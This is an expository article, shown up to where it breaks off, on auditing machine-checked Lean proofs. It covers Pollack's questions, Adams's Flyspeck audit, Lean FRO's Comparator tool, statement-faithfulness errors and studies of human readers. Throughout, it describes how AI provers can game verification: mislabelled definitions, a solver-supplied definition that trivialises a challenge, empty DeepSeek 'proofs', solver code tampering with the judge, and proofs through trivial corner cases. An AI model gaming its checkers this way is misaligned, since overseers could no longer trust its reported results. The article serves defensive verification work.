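The theorem has the right name, and it states that for every number *n* there is a larger *p* with the property `IsTwin`. But the definition of `IsTwin` only requires *p* to be prime and doesn't require the same of *p* + 2. The file therefore proves that there are infinitely many primes, a result known since Euclid, rather than the twin prime conjecture. Lean still compiles the file, the kernel accepts the proof, and the list of axioms contains nothing unusual.

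Anyone would notice the mistake in a file this short. In a project of a million lines, the definition may be in a different file from the theorem, under a name that every reader thinks they understand. Lean doesn't check that a name fits its definition, and an author can also give familiar notation a new meaning. An auditor can read the statement together with everything it depends on, or have a program compare the statement with a version written by someone trustworthy.

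### What appears on the screen

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, divides the problem of believing a formal proof into two questions: "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" To answer the second, a person must read the statement, any remaining assumptions, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. The person can skip lemmas and definitions that occur only inside the proof, because a trusted checker has already confirmed that the proof uses them correctly.

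Pollack also pointed out that a reader sees a string of characters while the checker works on a tree-shaped expression, a difficulty people often overlook. A reader who misunderstands how the two correspond will misunderstand what the checker accepted, even if the checker is perfect. He therefore wanted every system to have an official syntax with simple, exact rules for reading and printing it.

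Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), gives an example from the proof assistant HOL Light, which at that time could display this theorem about numbers:

```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

HOL Light displayed a true theorem as `?x. !y. y = x`. Since `?` means "there is" and `!` means "for all", the line appears to mean that every number equals some single number *x*, which is false. But the theorem contains a variable named `!y. y`, spaces included. If that variable is renamed *v*, the theorem means only that there is an *x* with *v* = *x*, which is trivially true. HOL Light also left types out of its display, so a theorem proved only for a type with one element could look like a theorem about everything.

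Freek Wiedijk turned Pollack's concern into a test he called Pollack-consistency. Kubota explains in a mailing list message that a system passes if it can correctly read back the formulas it has printed. HOL Light failed because it would read the line above as the false claim. Adams notes that Wiedijk found similar problems in Isabelle, Coq and Mizar. A system that printed "true" as "false" and made the opposite swap when reading would also pass, so passing doesn't guarantee that the printed formulas are right.

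### Adams's audit of the Kepler proof

Adams proposed that an independent expert should audit every major formal proof and assume malice instead of arguing that an innocent mistake is unlikely. The auditor first reruns the project in its own proof assistant and identifies the final theorem. The auditor then exports the proof and replays it in a system with a trustworthy kernel and an unambiguous display. Finally, the auditor uses that second system to examine the display settings, the axioms, the final statement and all the definitions behind it.

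In this procedure, the auditor avoids reading the project's own scripts, because problems are easy to miss there. To demonstrate this, Adams took a page of script from Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, and changed an exponent in one theorem from 2 to 4. The theorem was now false, but he got HOL Light to accept it by exploiting a weakness in the system, and challenged readers to find out how. Exporting the proof reveals the problem immediately, because the altered script fails to build in the version of HOL Light that records proofs.

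He then audited the main text of Flyspeck, about 450,000 lines. Replaying it took about 3.5 hours, or about seven with recording. The exported proof filled 159 megabytes, and HOL Zero, a small proof assistant he had designed for such checks, took six hours to process it. HOL Zero showed no added axioms and displayed the same final theorem as HOL Light.

That left the statement to read. It says that for every packing there is a constant *c* such that, for every radius *r* of at least 1,

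```
number of sphere centres within distance r  ≤  π·r³/√18 + c·r²
```

The conjecture is usually stated as a limit on density, so Adams had to connect that limit to the inequality that was proved. Each sphere has radius 1 and volume 4π/3, and the containing sphere has volume 4π*r*³/3, so dividing both sides by *r*³ turns the left side into the fraction of space that the spheres fill, apart from those that cross the boundary. The right side becomes π/√18 + *c*/*r*, which approaches π/√18, or about 74%, as *r* grows. He also checked that the definition of a packing requires any two centres to be at least 2 apart, which keeps spheres of radius 1 from overlapping.

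A full audit would have continued through the remaining definitions, including those of distance and ball. It would also have had to cover the computer calculations, which took about 5,000 hours in about 600 separate sessions. Adams acknowledged that his audit was not independent, because he had worked on Flyspeck.

### Comparator, step by step

After reading Adams's work, Chow (2025), in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, asked whether Lean could export a proof for separate software to validate. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO) was already developing a tool for this, originally for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Lean FRO's *Comparator* differs from Adams's procedure in one important way. His auditor reads the final statement after the replay, whereas Comparator's user supplies the intended statement in advance, in a challenge file. For the twin prime conjecture, that file could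 be

```
import Mathlib

def IsTwin (p : ℕ) : Prop := p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime

theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ IsTwin p := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` takes the place of a proof. The solver, who may be a person or an AI system, returns a solution file that contains the same theorem with a real proof. A configuration file tells Comparator what to check:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
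  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["twin_primes"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The three permitted axioms are the standard ones, and the last line adds the external checker nanoda. Comparator then does the following.

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox, where a program can read the computer's files but can write almost nowhere except the project's build folder. The challenge is trusted, so this is only an extra precaution.

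2. It exports the built challenge as plain data, again in a sandbox. Unlike lean4checker, Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly.

3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. Here the sandbox is essential, because it stops the solver's code from interfering with Lean or with the program that will judge the result.

4. It compares the two exports. For each listed theorem, it checks that the statement is the same on both sides, and so is every declaration that the statement uses. In the example, `twin_primes` uses `IsTwin`, which uses Mathlib's definition of a prime, which rests on multiplication, and so on down to the natural numbers. This step catches the false solution from the beginning of this section, because its `IsTwin` has a different definition. It also catches redefined notation, since the exports contain elaborated expressions and not the text that the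 solver typed.

5. It lists the axioms behind the solution's proof and rejects any that the configuration does not permit. This rules out gaps, which Lean records as an axiom called `sorryAx`, and assumptions that the solver invented.

6. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel and, if the user has asked for it, in nanoda. This rules out steps that don't follow, unless every checker used has a bug that lets them through.

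The solver can add any number of definitions and lemmas for use inside the proof, and the comparison ignores them. A program thus carries out Pollack's division of labour.

If every step succeeds, the listed theorems have the same statements as in the challenge and use only the permitted axioms, and the kernel accepts their proofs. This guarantee holds only if the challenge, everything it imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy, and the sandbox works. The user must also not have compiled the solution beforehand on the same machine, because its code could have altered the challenge file. This mistake is easy to make because people naturally open a new proof in an editor, which runs it.

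### Weaker checks

The crudest check is to search the solution's text for `sorry`. This finds gaps marked with `sorry` in the files searched, but it also flags the word in harmless comments, and it misses the false twin prime proof, which contains no suspicious words.

Banning more keywords gives only limited protection against false theorems. In *TAIL*, Vergo (2025) offered a template for AI-generated Lean proofs and a tool that scans them for banned keywords. He had chosen most of the tool's checks after seeing a language model misbehave. Jason Rute liked that the template separates the statement from the proof, but he could think of several ways to get a false theorem past the tool, and he expected them to work even if more keywords were banned. The tool would also reject good proofs, since some of the banned keywords have legitimate uses. Vergo eventually proposed dropping his own soundness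 checks and relying on established tools such as Comparator.

Listing the axioms a proof uses is much more reliable than searching its text. Niels Voss noted in a 2025 discussion that this check would have caught the empty "proofs" from DeepSeek's model. But it would not catch the false twin prime proof, because the list shows what a proof assumes and that proof assumes nothing unusual.

The table compares a text search with the four levels in Lean's guidance on validating proofs. The levels are cumulative, so an auditor who runs lean4checker has also listed the axioms.

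| Check | Gap in the theorem's own proof | Gap in an earlier result | Theorem inserted without a kernel check | Changed definition in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for `sorry` | usually caught | only if the search covers that file | missed | missed |
| Blue marks in the editor | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| Listing axioms | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| lean4checker | caught | caught | caught | missed |
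| Comparator | caught | caught | caught | caught |

Of these tools, only Comparator catches a changed definition, because only it receives a second copy of the statement. SafeVerify, an older community tool, also compares a submission with a target file. However, *SafeVerify* leaves sandboxing to its users and warns that code in a submission could modify files during compilation.

Benchmarks for AI provers have adopted Comparator. *FormalQualBench* (2026), from the company Math Inc., consists of theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. Each problem is a small file with the necessary definitions and one theorem whose proof is `sorry`, so it can serve as a challenge file. The instructions tell users to check all proofs with Comparator, although nanoda is off in the sample configuration. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems also accepts a solution only if it passes Comparator,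 and people review each new problem before it is added.

### Who writes the challenge file

Benchmark statements are written before anyone tries to prove them, but few other proofs start from a statement fixed in advance. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) called for challenge files that would state many open problems in advance, so that everyone would know what a solver has to prove, and wanted these files to import nothing beyond Mathlib. At the time, Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems stated in Lean, relied on more than 4,000 lines of supporting code outside Mathlib. Anyone using one of its statements as a challenge has to trust the lines that statement depends on.

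The formal statement of a famous conjecture is relatively easy to check, because many people want it to be right. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow pointed out that a lemma from a preprint is much harder. Nobody has stated it in Lean before, and an ordinary referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version says the same thing as the paper. Rute, commenting on Vergo's template, said it is often unrealistic to assume that the statement comes from an independent, trusted party.

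The auditor can then copy the statement and its definitions out of the solver's file, read them carefully, and use the copy as the challenge. Comparator will confirm that the proof establishes the statement the auditor read. This check is useful, but the solver chose the wording, and someone reading a plausible definition is less likely to notice what is missing than someone writing the definition from scratch.

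An independent author can make mistakes too. If the author of the challenge had forgotten the condition on *p* + 2, the false solution would have matched it exactly and passed. A later version of Mathlib can also change the meaning of a challenge by changing a definition it uses. The maintainers of Lean's leaderboard support two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. They test that every problem compiles in both, but not that it means the same in both.

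An auditor also has to judge which axioms to permit, and might allow one that stands for a published theorem too hard to formalise. Rute did not rule this out, but he thought every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge may ask for a number called `large` and a proof that it is greater than 37. Comparator will accept 38, and nothing can go wrong. But suppose that the challenge asks whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true:

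```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

In this challenge, `ChallengeSolution` is meant to be `True` or `False`, with a proof that the answer is correct. A solver can instead define it as `RiemannHypothesis`. The theorem then becomes "the Riemann Hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann Hypothesis holds", which has a one-word proof. Comparator checks the name and type of the missing definition, and both are correct. Lean FRO therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver supplies a definition. In this example, a simple program could do that check by accepting only `True` and `False`. If a challenge calls for a new mathematical object, a person has to decide whether the object answers the question.

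*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a wager that an AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and still turn out to be flawed. The proof counts only if it appears within a year of the post and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it without anyone finding the flaw for 48 hours. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. Better checkers would make the first kind of flaw rarer but would not help with errors in the statement.

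## How people read formal statements and where they go wrong

A program can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. This takes care even when the statement is short. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line, but the version its author first announced lacked a clause, and it took a long calculation to show that the omission was harmless.

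### Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis, line by line

The Riemann zeta function, written ζ, turns one complex number into another. If the real part of *s* is greater than 1, ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. For other values of *s* the sum diverges, but there is exactly one way to extend ζ to every complex number except 1 and keep it differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

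Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* reproduces Mathlib's formal version. Split into lines, with a comment after each, it is

```
∀ (s : ℂ),                          -- for every complex number s,
  riemannZeta s = 0 →               -- if ζ(s) is zero,
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →    -- and s is not a trivial zero,
  s ≠ 1 →                           -- and s is not the number 1,
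  s.re = 1 / 2                      -- then s has real part one half
```

`∀ (s : ℂ)` makes the claim about every complex number. The choice of ℂ matters because a version about real numbers would follow from the long-known fact that the only real zeros of ζ are the trivial ones.

`riemannZeta s = 0` means that `s` is a zero of the zeta function, provided `riemannZeta` is defined correctly. A reader of these five lines can't see that definition.

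The condition `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` excludes the trivial zeros. The symbols ¬ and ∃ mean "not" and "there exists". Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so *n* = 0 gives −2 and *n* = 1 gives −4. A reader who expects ℕ to start at 1 would think the exclusion begins at −4 and conclude that −2 is a counterexample to the whole statement. Because *s* is complex, Lean also converts *n* from a natural number to a complex number before multiplying, without showing this in the statement.

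The conclusion is `s.re = 1 / 2`, where `s.re` is the real part of `s`. Because the real part is a real number, Lean interprets `1 / 2` as one half. With natural numbers, `1 / 2` would be 0, since their division rounds down. The text is the same in both cases, so the reader has to work out the type or look it up in the editor.

### Why the number 1 needs a clause

At *s* = 1, the zeta function's sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and ζ(1) has no sensible value. But a Lean function must return a value for every input of its type. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain that excluding 1 from the type is possible but makes proofs awkward to write. Library authors therefore usually let a function return an arbitrary "junk" value wherever it is mathematically undefined. The best-known example is 1/0 = 0, which Rocq and Isabelle also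 use.

Nobody chose the junk value of ζ(1). It comes from division by zero inside the construction, which starts from a function Λ₀ that makes sense everywhere:

```
Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)
ζ(s) = π^(s/2) · Λ(s) / Γ(s/2)
```

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. As *s* approaches 1, the term 1/(1 − *s*) grows without limit, as it should. At *s* = 1, Lean evaluates 1/0 as 0, so the term vanishes. Since Γ(1/2) is the square root of π, the other factors cancel, and Lean's ζ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1. It is hard to tell by looking at this expression whether it equals zero.

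When Loeffler first announced the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, it had no clause `s ≠ 1`. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem in an online discussion. If Lean's ζ(1) were 0, then 1 would count as a non-trivial zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. Loeffler and Stoll worked out that Lean's junk value for ζ(1) is (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant. This is about −0.98, so the original version was equivalent to the intended one. The calculation was long and delicate, and they added a theorem about ζ near 1 to Mathlib specifically for it. With the clause added, a reader can check the statement without knowing Lean's value for ζ(1).

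They also warned that in automated discovery, an AI system might prove or refute a formal conjecture through an uninteresting corner case, and mathematicians might then believe that it had settled the intended one.

### Small errors that change a statement

The errors that recur in formal statements are mostly this small. Division by zero makes some false claims provable:

```
∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0
```

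In ordinary mathematics, the equation 1/*x* = 0 has no solution, but in Lean *x* = 0 satisfies it because Lean defines division by zero to be 0. The same thing happens in a long statement when a denominator can be zero and the statement doesn't exclude that case.

Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, a tool for reviewing Lean statements, use the example

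```
∀ n m : ℕ, n - m + m = n
```

The statement *n* − *m* + *m* = *n* needs the hypothesis that *m* is at most *n* when the variables are natural numbers, even though it looks like elementary algebra. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at 0, so for *n* = 0 and *m* = 1 the left side equals 1.

A theorem can have hypotheses that nothing satisfies. For example, if a theorem assumes both *n* < 3 and 5 < *n*, any conclusion follows, including 1 = 2. In a real project, the conflict is more likely to be between a visible hypothesis and a requirement inside a definition, which is much harder to see.

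Misplaced quantifiers can empty a statement of content. Suppose that *P*(*n*) is some property that is supposed to hold for every sufficiently large *n*:

```
intended:  ∃ N : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, N < n → P n
swapped:   ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ N : ℕ, N < n → P n
```

The intended version needs a single threshold *N* that works for all *n*. In the swapped version, *N* may depend on *n*, so one can take *N* = *n*. The condition *N* < *n* is then false, so the implication holds and the statement is true whatever *P* is.

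Finally, a definition may differ slightly from what its name suggests, and readers who know the mathematics well are the most likely to trust the name. The Dedekind zeta function is a counterpart of ζ for a number system larger than the rationals, and it has its own version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Google DeepMind warns that Mathlib's `dedekindZeta` is only the infinite sum, without the extension to other complex numbers. Where the sum does not converge, Lean returns the junk value 0. This makes 3/4 a "zero" of `dedekindZeta` whose real part is not 1/2, so the obvious way of writing the hypothesis in Lean is provably false. DeepMind's collection leaves the hypothesis out until Mathlib has the full function.

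Competition problems have typical faults of their own. *Discover and Prove* (2026) lists three that recur in benchmarks: the statement gives away the answer, it asks for less than the original problem, or it adds assumptions that a human contestant would not have. For instance, "find all real numbers whose square is 4" might become

```
theorem squares (x : ℝ) (h : x = 2 ∨ x = -2) : x ^ 2 = 4
```

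This reveals both solutions and leaves the solver to confirm that they work. The harder half, that no other solutions exist, has disappeared.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper about Google DeepMind's collection, classifies such errors by where they arise. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version doesn't match it. At the underspecified level, the text relies on an unstated convention. At the source level, the text differs from what its author meant. Contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements so far, most of which had translation errors. Comparing the Lean code with the text, however carefully, reveals only translation errors. To find the other two kinds, the reader has to know what the mathematician wanted to ask.

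### Erdős Problem 978

Thomas Bloom's website catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Problem 978 shows how an accurate translation can be wrong. The problem is about a polynomial *f* of degree *k* with integer coefficients that doesn't factor into smaller ones. A number is *m*-power-free if no prime raised to the power *m* divides it. The question originally posted on the website was whether there are infinitely many *n* for which *f*(*n*) is (*k* − 2)-power-free.

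If *k* = 3 and *f*(*x*) = *x*³ + 2, then *k* − 2 is 1. A number is 1-power-free only if no prime divides it, so the only such numbers are 1 and −1. Since *n*³ + 2 equals 1 or −1 only when *n* = −1, a two-line proof shows that the answer for this polynomial is no.

Requiring a larger *k* doesn't save the question. Take the polynomial of degree 5

```
f(x) = x(x+1)(x+2)(x+3)(x+4) + 8
```

Any five consecutive whole numbers include at least two even ones, one of them a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. Every value of *f* is then a multiple of 8 as well: *f*(1) = 128 and *f*(2) = 728. Since 8 is 2³, no value is 3-power-free, and the answer is no again. (A calculation modulo 5 confirms that this polynomial doesn't factor.)

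An AI system that submitted either example could truthfully report a Lean proof that settles the question as posted, without having contributed anything to number theory. According to *Formal Conjectures*, several attempts to formalise the problem led to a more careful wording. The revised question requires *k* to be greater than 3, which rules out *x*³ + 2, and not to be a power of two. It also requires that for every prime *p* there is some *n* for which *p* to the power *k* − 2 does not divide *f*(*n*). The polynomial of degree 5 fails this last condition at *p* = 2. Mathematicians often leave out such conditions because they expect readers to ignore trivial cases, but a theorem prover searches for any case that works.

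Some faults in formal statements are harmless. The Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124 contained an unintended hypothesis. Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove the statement, and the proof did not use the extra hypothesis, so it also proves the intended statement.

An audit of 100 statements that the *Formal Conjectures* paper uses to test AI systems found 14 that were unfaithful, which the paper treats as a lower bound. This gives an idea of how common these faults are, although the statements were mostly solved problems and simple checks. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements were likely to make a proof worth less than it seemed.

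That figure is misleading for someone who audits finished proofs, because provers succeed most often on statements that a formalization error has made easy. Suppose 30 of 1,000 open conjectures have such an error in their formal versions. A prover that settles all 30, along with 1 in 100 of the others, will produce about 40 results, and three quarters of them will concern the wrong statement. *Formal Conjectures* reports a similar pattern with Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, which regularly attempts to prove or refute the statements in the collection. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find faulty statements. The maintainers therefore inspect the statement by hand whenever somebody proves an open conjecture.

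Other projects reuse these statements. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 conjectures, takes 50 from the collection. An automatic pipeline wrote the other 18, and one of the paper's authors checked each against the original problem. A check by one reader is only as reliable as that person's ability to notice such faults.

### Two experiments with temporal logic

The most informative experiments on people reading formal statements concern temporal logic, a family of languages for describing how something changes over time. Engineers use it to specify how hardware, software and robots should behave. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a common claim in the research literature that people can easily interpret such specifications. They had examined 25 papers that made the claim, and none had tested it on human readers.

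The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and researchers in formal methods. Each worked through 30 scenarios from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each scenario showed the board and a formal specification of what the blue team could do, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. The three possible answers were: yes; no, because no plan could meet the specification; and no, because blue could meet it and still lose. Participants first received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and earned money for each correct answer.

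On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would give 33%. They were right more often than wrong when the specification was valid, but not when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The 13 people familiar with formal methods were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

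Each scenario presented the specification as a formula, indented English text, or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. This counts against the idea that the symbols are the main obstacle. Someone who understands every word of a rule may still not think of the case in which it goes wrong.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people with some training. They began the project after hearing a roboticist give a short introduction to linear temporal logic that contained a mistake neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They drew the questions from a preparatory round with 90 students. The later rounds involved 57 students, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

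| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English, wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula, wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing a formula was about twice as error-prone as reading one. This complicates the advice that an auditor should write a challenge file instead of reading the solver's statement. The auditor's version may well contain more mistakes. But a mistake in it will usually produce a mismatch that somebody has to explain, whereas a misreading goes unnoticed.

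The mistakes followed patterns. One formula concerned a red light, with `X` meaning "at the next step":

```
R => X(X(X(R)))
```

This formula means that if the light is on at the start, it will be on three steps later. Many readers thought the rule applied at all times, as if it began with "whenever". Another formula means that whenever the light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Eight readers concluded that the light blinks forever, but the formula also holds if the light never comes on, because its condition is never met. People reading a Lean theorem make the same mistake when they don't notice that nothing satisfies its hypotheses.

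### How far this applies to Lean

The percentages from these experiments probably do not apply to mathematicians reading Lean. Most participants in the capture-the-flag study had no training in formal methods, and they had to work out the consequences of a specification, which is harder than comparing it with an English sentence. The researchers whom Greenman and colleagues tested are a closer match. Mathematicians might do better still, since they use "for all" and "there exists" every day. Lean is harder in another way, because much of a statement's meaning lies in definitions that the reader doesn't see. The temporal formulas were self-contained, so neither experiment measured how people handle hidden definitions.

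The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over. Siu and colleagues also found signs of it in Greenman's data, and they cite earlier work that found it among computer scientists reading the specification language Z. An auditor who moves on after seeing a Lean statement behave properly in a typical case is doing what the players did when they found one winning plan. Mathematicians also habitually fill in conditions that everyone takes for granted, which helps them read a journal article but can hide a missing hypothesis in a Lean statement.

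The evidence from Lean itself is less direct. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Che and colleagues report that an agent running GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements but were faithful for only 57.7%. In the human audit, three reviewers scored each translation from 0 to 10. Che and colleagues counted an average of at least 8 as faithful and an average of at most 5 as unfaithful, and gave no verdict in between. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared Lean statements with the research papers they came from, and each then checked papers a colleague had already reviewed. They found 21 discrepancies in projects that compiled without gaps.

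These studies use human judgement to measure the translations, so they provide little evidence of how often the humans are wrong. Agreement between readers is only a partial substitute for that evidence, because two readers who overlook the same corner case can still agree. *FormalTCS* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the task. For *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), 14 people familiar with Lean rated how closely formal proofs followed Euclid's text, but their ratings don't measure whether they can find errors. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a controlled comparison in which software engineers would read the same five specifications in Lean and in another formal language. The engineers would be new to both languages, so the results would provide little evidence about expert readers.

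Che and colleagues' data contain one clear case of a human reader going wrong. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that if *n* is not prime, *n* divides (*n* − 1)!, except when *n* = 4. An annotator who went through a set of Lean translations twice marked two versions of this exercise as faithful. Both are false at *n* = 0, because 0 is not prime, Lean computes 0 − 1 as 0, the factorial of 0 is 1, and 0 does not divide 1. The textbook's readers would never think of *n* = 0, and apparently the annotator didn't either, but a program that tried small numbers found the counterexample at once.

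### Tracing definitions

Even careful readers miss these things, so an auditor needs methods that don't depend on noticing them. The most basic, which Pollack called for, is to list every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly.

Che and colleagues illustrate this with a function `clamp lo hi x`, which moves *x* into the interval from `lo` to `hi`, and a function `score x`, which clamps *x* between 0 and 100. A theorem that scores are never negative mentions `score` but not `clamp`. Suppose somebody rewrites `clamp` so that it behaves differently when the interval is empty, and `clamp 5 0 7` changes from 5 to 0. Every proof still compiles, and the theorem's text stays the same. Their tool records which definitions a reviewer relied on and prompts a new review when one changes.

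They tried this on 229 pairs of successive Mathlib revisions, treating all 12,898 theorems as already reviewed. The tool marked 118 of the reviews as needing to be redone, including 78 of theorems whose own text had not changed. A reviewer who looked only at the edited statements would have missed those 78.

*MechAlign* (2026) describes a review that works from such lists. It covers 201 theorems in OpenAI's public collection of AI-written mathematics and traces each theorem's dependencies to the definitions and conditions that fix its meaning. Producing the list is mechanical, but somebody still has to understand the definitions on it. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the list leads from `riemannZeta` through Λ₀ to an integral of another special function, and few auditors will want to check by eye that these definitions produce ζ.

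### Test lemmas and known examples

A test lemma is a small theorem that a definition ought to satisfy. Instead of judging the definition directly, the auditor reads the lemma and lets Lean check its proof. In the false proof of the twin prime conjecture from the previous section, `IsTwin p` was supposed to mean that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime, but it required only *p* to be prime. Two tests might be

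```
example : IsTwin 11
example : ¬ IsTwin 7
```

The test with 11 passes under both the correct and the faulty definition, so it doesn't distinguish them. The test with 7 exposes the fault. Because 9 is not prime, 7 should not have the property, but under the faulty definition it does, so nobody can prove the lemma. People tend to look for confirming cases, so an auditor should deliberately include examples that the definition ought to reject.

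*Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements and another 608 that develop the theory of new definitions, which together make up more than a third of the collection. Known results can test a whole conjecture in the same way. Hadamard matrices are square grids of 1s and −1s with a special symmetry, and one is conjectured to exist of size 4*k* for every positive *k*. Mathematicians have proved this for *k* up to 166, so if a prover refuted the formal version for *k* = 10, the definition would be wrong. For a theorem with several hypotheses, the most useful example is an object that satisfies all of them, since its existence proves that they do not contradict one another.

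Sometimes a few lemmas determine a definition completely. Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* lists two that determine `riemannZeta` away from 1. One states that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and the other that it equals the familiar sum when the real part of *s* is greater than 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers without 1 has both properties. An auditor who has read the two lemmas can therefore skip the integrals in the definition, since the clause `s ≠ 1` excludes the only point where the lemmas don't fix the value.

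Even these lemmas take some care to read. The sum in Mathlib starts at *n* = 0, which adds a term, 1/0ˢ, that textbooks leave out. Lean evaluates this term as 0, so it doesn't change the sum here. Mathlib also has a version that starts at 1, for readers who would rather not rely on this.

New definitions usually have much less support. In the discussion Rute started about unsolved problems, Joseph Myers distinguished between having enough lemmas to be confident that a definition means what its author intended and having enough to prove significant results with it. An auditor needs only enough to be confident of the meaning. Elliot Glazer thought people had examined `RiemannHypothesis` thoroughly by then, but nobody can claim that about a definition an AI system has just written.

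### Letting a program probe the statement

Some checks need no knowledge of the subject. Che and colleagues' tool runs three on every statement. It searches for a counterexample by trying small or random values. It replaces the conclusion with `False`, and if the new statement is provable, the hypotheses contradict one another. It also removes each hypothesis separately, and if the theorem still holds, that hypothesis may not belong there.

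They ran these checks on 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The tool found counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses in 47 statements, only two of which were labelled faithful. Both came from the exercise about factorials, so the tool was arguably right about all 47. If unnecessary hypotheses also count as a warning, the tool flagged 85 statements, ten of them wrongly according to the labels.

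A warning from these checks therefore deserves attention, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a statement is faithful, because the checks found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the English text. Automated judges that compare the Lean code with that text find many more of these, though they also raise more false alarms.

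### Proving that two formulations agree

An auditor can also state the same idea differently and prove in Lean that the two versions are equivalent. Fungrim, an online reference on mathematical functions, states the Riemann Hypothesis without mentioning trivial zeros. In its version, every zero with real part between 0 and 1 inclusive has real part 1/2.

To derive Mathlib's version from this one, take a zero *s* that is neither trivial nor equal to 1. Its real part cannot be 1 or more, because Loeffler and Stoll proved that ζ has no zeros there. If its real part were negative, 1 − *s* would have real part greater than 1. An equation due to Riemann expresses ζ(*s*) as ζ(1 − *s*) times factors that vanish only at the negative even numbers, so *s* would be a trivial zero. The real part of *s* therefore lies between 0 and 1, and Fungrim's version gives 1/2.

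In the other direction, a zero with real part between 0 and 1 is not a trivial zero, since those are negative. Applying Mathlib's version also requires that the zero isn't 1, which holds in Lean because the junk value ζ(1) ≈ −0.98 is not 0. But this comparison could not have revealed that the first announced version lacked the clause `s ≠ 1`, because Fungrim's condition also covers the number 1. If the junk value in Lean had been 0, that first version and Fungrim's would both have been false, and therefore still equivalent.

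Such a proof exposes mistakes in the parts where the two formulations differ. If somebody had written `n + 2` instead of `n + 1`, −2 would no longer be an excluded zero, and the proof would fail. But both versions use `riemannZeta`, so a fault in that definition would affect them equally. A formulation by Brandon Gomes and Alex Kontorovich would allow a more independent comparison, because it starts from the alternating sum 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − … instead of ζ. Loeffler and Stoll mention it in their paper but say they have not tried to prove it equivalent to theirs.

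The best time to prove that two formulations of a conjecture are equivalent is while the conjecture is still open, because nobody can yet do it simply by proving each formulation separately.

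## Translating formal statements back into ordinary language

Most mathematicians can't read Lean, so they can't tell whether a formal theorem matches what they meant. Back-translation gives them a prose version to check instead. A language model that hasn't seen the original text translates the formal theorem into ordinary mathematical language, and a person or a second model compares the translation with the original.

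### A changed quantifier, caught and hidden

The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.) *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses this theorem to show how a plausible Lean version can go wrong. With the hypotheses left out, a faithful conclusion and one with inverted quantifiers are

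```
faithful:  ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
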